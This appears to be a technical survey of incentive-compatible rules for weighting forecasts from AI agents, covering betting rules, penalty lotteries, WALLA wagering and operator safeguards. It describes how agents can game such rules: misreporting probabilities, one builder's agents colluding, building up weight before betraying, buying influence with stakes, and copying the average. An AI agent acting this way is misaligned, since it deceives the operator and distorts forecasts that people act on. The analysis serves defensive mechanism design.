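Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that an agent wants to maximize its weight before normalization. They consider rules that multiply the weight by a function of the forecast and the outcome, and show that such a rule rewards honest forecasts exactly when the function is a proper score. The multiplier 1 − η × Brier score meets this condition. At η = ½, an agent that believes 70% expects a multiplier of 0.895 if it reports 70%. If it reports 93%, the forecast that exponential weighting at η = 2 would reward most, it expects 0.869.

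They also prove that groups can't raise their total expected weight by misreporting together. The proof assumes that each member calculates its expected weight from its own belief, which fails when one builder owns the whole group. Suppose a builder's two agents believe 50% and 90%. If both report 70%, their combined Brier score improves by 0.08 whether or not the event happens. The builder is certain to gain weight, and the operator can no longer see that the agents disagreed.

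A proper score can't protect an operator who judges the ensemble by a different measure. Roughgarden and Schrijvers study absolute error, under which an agent that believes the probability of yes is 49% does best to report 0%. If a second agent is sure of yes, the operator receives reports of 0% and 100%, which together favour neither outcome, although the agents' beliefs clearly favour yes.

Rewarding agents with a proper score restores honesty, but the weights then track that score when they should track absolute error. An agent that always says 50% has an average absolute error of 0.5, and so does an agent that is always certain but alternates between right and wrong. Their average Brier scores are 0.25 and 0.50, so the first agent gains weight relative to the second. An adversary can let the first agent build up weight and then make it confidently wrong.

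With honest agents, a randomized rule can bring regret per question down to zero under absolute error. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that, under mild technical conditions, no rule can do this with selfish agents, however many questions they answer and whether or not the rule rewards honest forecasts. Their best randomized rule guarantees a long-run loss of at most 2.62 times the best agent's. An operator can avoid the problem by judging the ensemble with the same proper score that sets the weights.

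### Agents that want a larger share of the next forecast

Freeman and colleagues use an idea from betting to remove the incentive to misreport that normalization brings back. Each agent stakes a fraction η of its weight on every question, and gets back the stake multiplied by

1 − own Brier score + weighted average Brier score of all agents

The rest of its weight stays put, so the update is

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (own Brier score − weighted average Brier score))

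The new weights add up to one without normalization. In the bill example, with equal starting weights and η = ½, agents A, B and C have weights of 0.37, 0.34 and 0.29 after the update if the bill passes. Exponential weighting at the same rate gives the same weights to two decimal places.

The incentives differ because an agent's new weight is now a linear function of its own Brier score. The forecast with the best expected score therefore also gives the agent the highest expected weight. The table uses the earlier example of an agent that believes 70% while 19 others, with equal weights, forecast 90%.

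| Report | Expected Brier score | Expected weight, exponential weighting, η = 2 | Expected weight, betting rule, η = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.51 | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 6.4% | 5.0% |
| 70% | 0.21 | 5.7% | 5.1% |
| 90% | 0.25 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 100% | 0.30 | 4.6% | 4.9% |

Freeman and colleagues prove that regret is at most 2√(T ln N) for N agents and T questions. For 20 agents and 400 questions, this bound is 69, compared with 1.5 for exponential weighting with the Brier score and the substitution step. The proof does not use the Brier score's curvature, and Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a rule that rewards honest forecasts could exploit it.

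In practice the gap is much smaller. They tested the rule on a contest run by the news site FiveThirtyEight, in which people gave probabilities for 267 American football games a season. They drew random groups from the 302 people who had forecast every game in 2018–2019, and from 375 people the season after. The betting rule had almost the same regret as a standard multiplicative rule, though exponential weighting did better than both. The test replayed the same forecasts under every rule, so it measures the accuracy lost by using a rule that rewards honesty, but not any accuracy that more honest forecasts might add.

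The rule rewards honest forecasts only from agents that look just one question ahead. An agent that expects to beat its rivals later has a slight reason to be cautious now, and one that expects to lose has a slight reason to take risks. For example, suppose two agents have equal weights, η is ½, and one believes 70% while the other says 50%. If the first agent expects to beat its rival by 0.05 on the next question and cares only about its weight after that question, its best report now is 69.95% instead of 70%.

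#### When the operator runs one agent per question

An operator who saves money by running only one agent on each question sees only that agent's score. Freeman and colleagues have a rule that rewards honest forecasts in this case, but its regret grows with T^(2/3) instead of √T. *Incentive-compatible Bandits* (Zimmert and Marinov, 2024) reduces this to roughly √(NT), which is close to the best possible even when all agents are honest. It relies on the same principle, that any update rewards honest forecasts if an agent's next weight decreases linearly with its own proper loss.

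These are long-run results. For 20 agents and 400 questions, the bound is about 1,070 for the older rule and 820 for one of the newer ones. Both exceed 400, the most that any rule can lose in total.

### Agents that plan ahead

A builder usually cares about influence over a whole season. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) shows that ordinary exponential weighting gives agents with this goal a reason to report nearly honestly if the learning rate, η, is small enough. When η is below ¼, reporting a probability more than 4η away from its belief always gives an agent less expected weight than some closer report would, whatever the other agents do and whichever future questions it cares about. The result assumes that agents regard the questions as independent and don't revise their beliefs after seeing other forecasts.

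The 4η limit is very cautious. At η = 0.1, it allows a report to differ from the belief by 40 percentage points. A formula in the proof implies a much tighter limit of about 0.75η in probability, because it keeps the log-odds of the best report within 3η of the log-odds of the belief.

| Learning rate η | Limit of 4η | Tighter limit | Relative weight after leading by 0.05 for 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
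| 0.02 | 8 points | 1.5 points | 1.1 times |
| 0.05 | 20 points | 3.7 points | 1.3 times |
| 0.1 | 40 points | 7.5 points | 1.6 times |
| 0.2 | 80 points | 15 points | 2.7 times |

If an agent's belief is correct, misreporting it by δ worsens its expected Brier score by δ². At η = 0.1, each agent's expected score therefore worsens by at most 0.0056 per question. But a lower η also shifts less weight to better forecasters. As the last column shows, an agent that has been much better than another for 100 questions gets only 1.6 times the other's weight at η = 0.1, compared with 12 times at η = ½.

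To allow for misreporting, Frongillo and colleagues bound belief regret, which is the ensemble's total loss minus what the best agent would have lost had it reported its beliefs. They prove that belief regret is at most 2√(10T ln N) when η is chosen to suit T. With N = 20 agents and T = 400 questions, this bound is 219. Always answering 50% would lose only 100 in total, so the bound is not useful at that scale. Combining the tighter limit on misreporting with the Brier score's regret bound reduces it to about 85, which is still too loose to help.

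#### An exactly honest lottery

For years nobody had a rule that was exactly honest for agents that plan ahead and also brought regret per question down to zero. Komiyama, Mehta and Mortazavi (2025), in *No-Regret Incentive-Compatible Online Learning under Exact Truthfulness with Non-Myopic Experts*, found one by adapting a lottery that Jens Witkowski and colleagues had designed for forecasting contests. Before each new question, the operator does the following:

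1. For every past question, draw one of the N agents at random.
2. Give that agent a penalty point with probability ½ + ¼ × its Brier score on the question. Nobody else gets a point for that question.
3. Add up each agent's points. The agent with the fewest supplies the next forecast, with ties broken at random.
4. When the next question resolves, throw away all the draws and start again.

An operator who wants weights instead of a single winner can run the lottery thousands of times and weight each agent by its share of the wins.

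The lottery rewards honest forecasts because an agent can affect only its chance of getting a penalty point, and that chance rises linearly with its Brier score. A point never helps, so the agent does best by minimizing its expected Brier score on every question, which means reporting its belief. Redrawing old lotteries also helps keep forecasts honest, because if the draws were permanent, an agent could find out that it was far behind and start taking risks.

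Giving out at most one point per question ignores all but one agent's score, but the limit helps keep forecasts honest. Komiyama and colleagues prove that if every agent can get a point on the same question, honest forecasting is no longer always an agent's best strategy, even with two agents and two questions. All the scores depend on the same outcome, so avoiding a point may be worth more if the event happens than if it doesn't. The agent then gains by shifting its forecast towards the outcome under which the contest will be close.

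Honest forecasting is an agent's best strategy only if it also believes that the questions are independent, including how the other agents will do on them. Suppose a rival forecasts 90% on the first question, and the agent thinks the result will show how good the rival is. If the event happens, the rival will be unbeatable from then on; otherwise, it will keep doing badly. The agent can win only if the event doesn't happen, so it should forecast 0%, even if it believes the event is 70% likely. Political questions that all depend on one election come close to this situation.

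The known regret bound for exactly honest rules is much weaker than Hedge's. Komiyama and colleagues prove a bound that grows with √(TN) log T, whereas Hedge's general bound grows with √(T ln N). Increasing the number of agents from 20 to 100 multiplies √N by 2.2 but √(ln N) by only 1.2. Komiyama and colleagues conjecture that no exactly honest rule can do better than √(TN), but they have not proved it.

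The lottery can give the best agent little more than an equal weight, even after hundreds of questions. Suppose one of 20 agents averages a score of 0.15 over 400 questions, where lower is better, and each of the others averages 0.20. The best agent can expect 10.75 penalty points and each rival 11, but luck typically moves each total by about 3. By a rough calculation, the best agent wins the lottery 5.7% of the time, compared with 5% under equal weights. Exponential weighting gives it 12% of the weight at η = 0.05 and nearly all the weight at η = ½.

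The original contest lottery, which gives prizes rather than penalties, has the same weakness. Frongillo and colleagues illustrate it with one perfect forecaster and many who are always completely wrong. With 20 entrants, the perfect forecaster wins a point on 10% of questions and each of the others on about 5%. After 100 questions, the perfect forecaster averages about 10 points, and the luckiest of the others typically has 9.

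Freeman and colleagues tested a similar lottery on the football data and found that it did worse than their betting rule, particularly with many forecasters. They expect the betting rule to be the better choice in practice even when agents look ahead, because planners had so little to gain under it in their examples. That seems right for an ensemble of AI agents, where a 0.05-point shift in a report matters far less than a rule's ability to distinguish between agents.

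### Letting agents choose their stakes

The rules so far base an agent's weight on its record. A wagering mechanism instead lets the agent choose a stake on each question and pays it according to its score. The stakes can serve as weights, so an agent with special knowledge of one question can raise its weight on that question alone by staking more.

In the classic version, the weighted-score wagering mechanism, an agent that stakes w receives

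w × (own score − stake-weighted average score of all agents)

where the score can be 1 minus the Brier score. The payments add up to zero, so the operator never loses money. The best stake, however, is all or nothing. An agent that expects to beat the average should bet as much as it can, and any other agent should bet nothing.

WALLA, the mechanism by Luo and colleagues whose learned wagers came up earlier, changes the payment to

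w × (own score − baseline − c × w)

The baseline depends only on the other agents, so an agent's own report can't change it. Honest reporting is therefore best for any stake, even if the agent updates its belief after seeing the other forecasts. The term c × w penalizes large stakes, so the best stake is the agent's expected advantage over the baseline divided by 2c, or zero if the agent expects to do worse. With c = ½, an agent that expects to beat the baseline by 0.05 should stake 0.05.

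The baseline has two versions. WALLA I uses the stake-weighted average of the others' scores, and WALLA II uses the score of their stake-weighted average forecast. The table shows the payments in the bill example if each agent stakes 10 cents, c is ½ and stakes are measured in dollars.

| Mechanism | A (0.9), if yes / if no | B (0.6), if yes / if no | C (0.3), if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-score | +2.1¢ / −3.9¢ | +0.6¢ / +0.6¢ | −2.7¢ / +3.3¢ |
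| WALLA I | +2.7¢ / −6.4¢ | +0.4¢ / +0.4¢ | −4.6¢ / +4.5¢ |
| WALLA II | +2.4¢ / −6.6¢ | −0.5¢ / −0.5¢ | −4.8¢ / +4.2¢ |

Under the weighted-score mechanism and WALLA I, B makes money whatever happens because its forecast equals the average of the other two. An agent that knows nothing can earn this risk-free profit by copying the average. WALLA II pays nothing for copying the average and still charges the tax, so it is the better choice where copying is a concern.

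WALLA II has its own oddity, in that an agent can profit when a rival's forecast improves. Suppose an agent believes an event has a 70% chance, and its two rivals, with equal stakes, forecast 90% and 50%. The rivals' average matches the agent's belief. If the second rival moves to 70%, the average becomes 80%, and the agent's expected payment rises.

Both versions can lose money for the operator. If scores are between 0 and 1, the operator loses at most 1/(4c) per question, or 50 cents at c = ½, however many agents take part. The loss comes close to that limit when one agent stakes a dollar on a perfect forecast while the others stake almost nothing on terrible ones. Doubling c halves the maximum loss but also halves every agent's best stake.

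#### How WALLA performed

Luo and colleagues tested WALLA with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, they gave each biomedical question to four copies of a medical model and a relevant abstract to only one of them. WALLA I was right 87% of the time, compared with 72% for equal weights and 88% for a method trained with access to every model's internals.

In the synthetic forecasting benchmark, one copy of a model received evidence that the others lacked. That evidence often made the right forecast less certain, so any rule that gives more weight to confident agents fails. The table shows how far the forecasts were from the correct probabilities, measured by KL divergence (lower is better).

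| Weights | 4 copies | 12 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| By the model's confidence | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| WALLA I | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| Trained centrally | 0.01 | 0.02 |

WALLA came close to the central method with four copies but fell well behind with 12. Small stakes from 11 uninformed copies add up.

The experiments kept the models' forecasts fixed, so they show that models can learn when to stake but don't test whether a strategic agent would report honestly. All four models also had negative average payments on a general-knowledge benchmark, which would lead an independent builder to withdraw, although for two of the models the interval included zero.

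An agent that cares more about influence than money can buy influence with a large stake. If 19 agents stake 5 cents each and another stakes a dollar, the agent staking a dollar gets 51% of the weight. If it has no real advantage over the others, this costs it an expected 50 cents per question at c = ½, which is cheap if someone will act on the forecast. Stakes therefore need a cap, for the same reason that weights do.

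### Paying for contribution

Stakes reward an agent for beating the others, while an operator wants agents that improve the combined forecast. In the earlier example, agent J was the least accurate of three but deserved the largest weight because G and H nearly duplicated each other. Under WALLA II, J would compare its error variance of 1.3 with 0.975 for the average of G and H, and would stake nothing. G would compare its variance of 1.0 with 0.825 for the average of H and J, and would also stake nothing. Agents that know only their average accuracy would all lose to the pool of the others, so nobody would bet. Luo and colleagues expect changing models and questions to keep agents taking part. WALLA suits agents whose knowledge varies from question to question, but it does little to reward an agent whose errors consistently differ from the others'.

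Rewarding an agent for how much its forecast improves the ensemble's score, as in Budescu and Chen's contribution weights, brings back the incentive to misreport. The agent can't affect the score the ensemble would get without it, so its expected reward is highest when the combined forecast matches its belief. Suppose it has a quarter of the weight and believes 70%, and the others average 65%. An honest report gives a combined forecast of 66.25%, so the agent would report 85% to bring it to 70%.

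The ensemble improves if only one agent does this and its belief is the best available, but if several do it without knowing what the others will report, they overshoot. Exponentiated gradient, the update rule that competes with the best mixture, has a worse version of this problem. It rewards an agent for pushing the forecast in the right direction, so if the ensemble forecast is 60%, an agent with a small weight and a belief of 70% gains most by reporting 100%.

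An operator who wants both honest forecasts and a diverse ensemble can pay builders by their agents' own proper scores, compared with a baseline they can't influence, and use each agent's contribution to the ensemble only to decide which agents to keep. Builders who value a place in the ensemble will still have some reason to game the selection, but they can't profit from it on every question.

### When the best agent changes

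Freeman and colleagues, Frongillo and colleagues, and Komiyama and colleagues all measure regret against a single best agent, and none proves a bound on tracking regret. Luo and colleagues report a "dynamic regret", but it is a measured gap to the best model on each question, with no guarantee.

For agents that look one question ahead, though, a bound follows from Freeman and colleagues' own proof. The operator applies the betting rule and then adds a sharing step, which replaces each weight v with (1 − α)v + α/N. The agent can't influence the shared part, and its new weight is still a straight-line function of its Brier score, so honesty survives. No weight falls below α/N. Repeating the original proof on each stretch between switches shows that, for η up to ½, tracking regret with k switches is at most

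[(k + 1) ln N + k ln(1/α) + (T − k − 1) ln(1/(1 − α))] / η + ηT

Honesty and tracking are compatible, at least in principle. With 20 agents, 400 questions, three switches and the best settings, the bound is 218, compared with 14.7 for Fixed Share. The bound would fall to 0.05 per question only after about 72,000 questions.

The rule should do much better than its bound guarantees, because its weights move almost exactly like Fixed Share's at the same learning rate. At η = ½ and α = 1%, the new leader in the earlier two-agent example would again catch up after about 30 questions.

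There appears to be no comparable result for agents that plan further ahead. An operator could run the penalty lottery on only the last few hundred questions and still reward honest forecasts, since the argument for honesty holds for any set of questions fixed in advance. But the lottery hardly distinguishes agents even after 400 questions, so it can't track changes in their relative accuracy.

### Practical safeguards

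An operator that builds all its agents in-house can skip most of these safeguards, which matter when outside builders benefit from the weight their agents earn. It should select versions and train agents on the Brier score, never on the weight they earn, and can then use exponential weighting.

For outside agents, the betting rule with η at ½ or below and a small switch rate is a good default. If the operator prefers exponential weighting, a rate of 0.1 or less keeps the gain from misreporting small. Slow updates also lead builders to waste less effort on modelling their rivals, as Frongillo and colleagues point out, because there is little to win by it. But a betrayer also loses weight slowly, so the operator needs a separate way to suspend an agent.

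Capping each agent's weight at 30% would have kept the combined forecast in the earlier betrayal example at 63% instead of 9%. If the event happened, the Brier score would have been 0.14 instead of 0.83. The cap reduces accuracy when one agent deserves more than 30% of the weight.

A cap on weights also distorts incentives. An agent just below the cap gains almost no weight from a good result but takes the full loss of weight from a bad one, so it does best to stay close to the other forecasts. This is rare if the cap is well above the weights agents normally reach.

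**Verified identities.** Caps and equal starting shares work only if a builder can't gain weight by entering many copies of an agent. The operator can verify who owns each agent and apply both limits to each builder's agents as a group. If one builder entered ten copies alongside 19 agents from different builders, the copies would then share 5% of the starting weight instead of 34%. Verification doesn't stop friends from entering near-identical agents, so the operator should also merge agents whose errors are almost the same, whoever owns them.

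**Hidden forecasts.** The operator should collect every forecast before showing any, and publish weights only occasionally. The agent that reported 15% gained only because it knew the others would say 90%. Hiding forecasts also stops agents from copying the ensemble's average. But an agent can often guess what the others will say from a market price, which the operator can't hide. A builder who sees its agent's weight every month can also still learn by trial and error which habits raise that weight.
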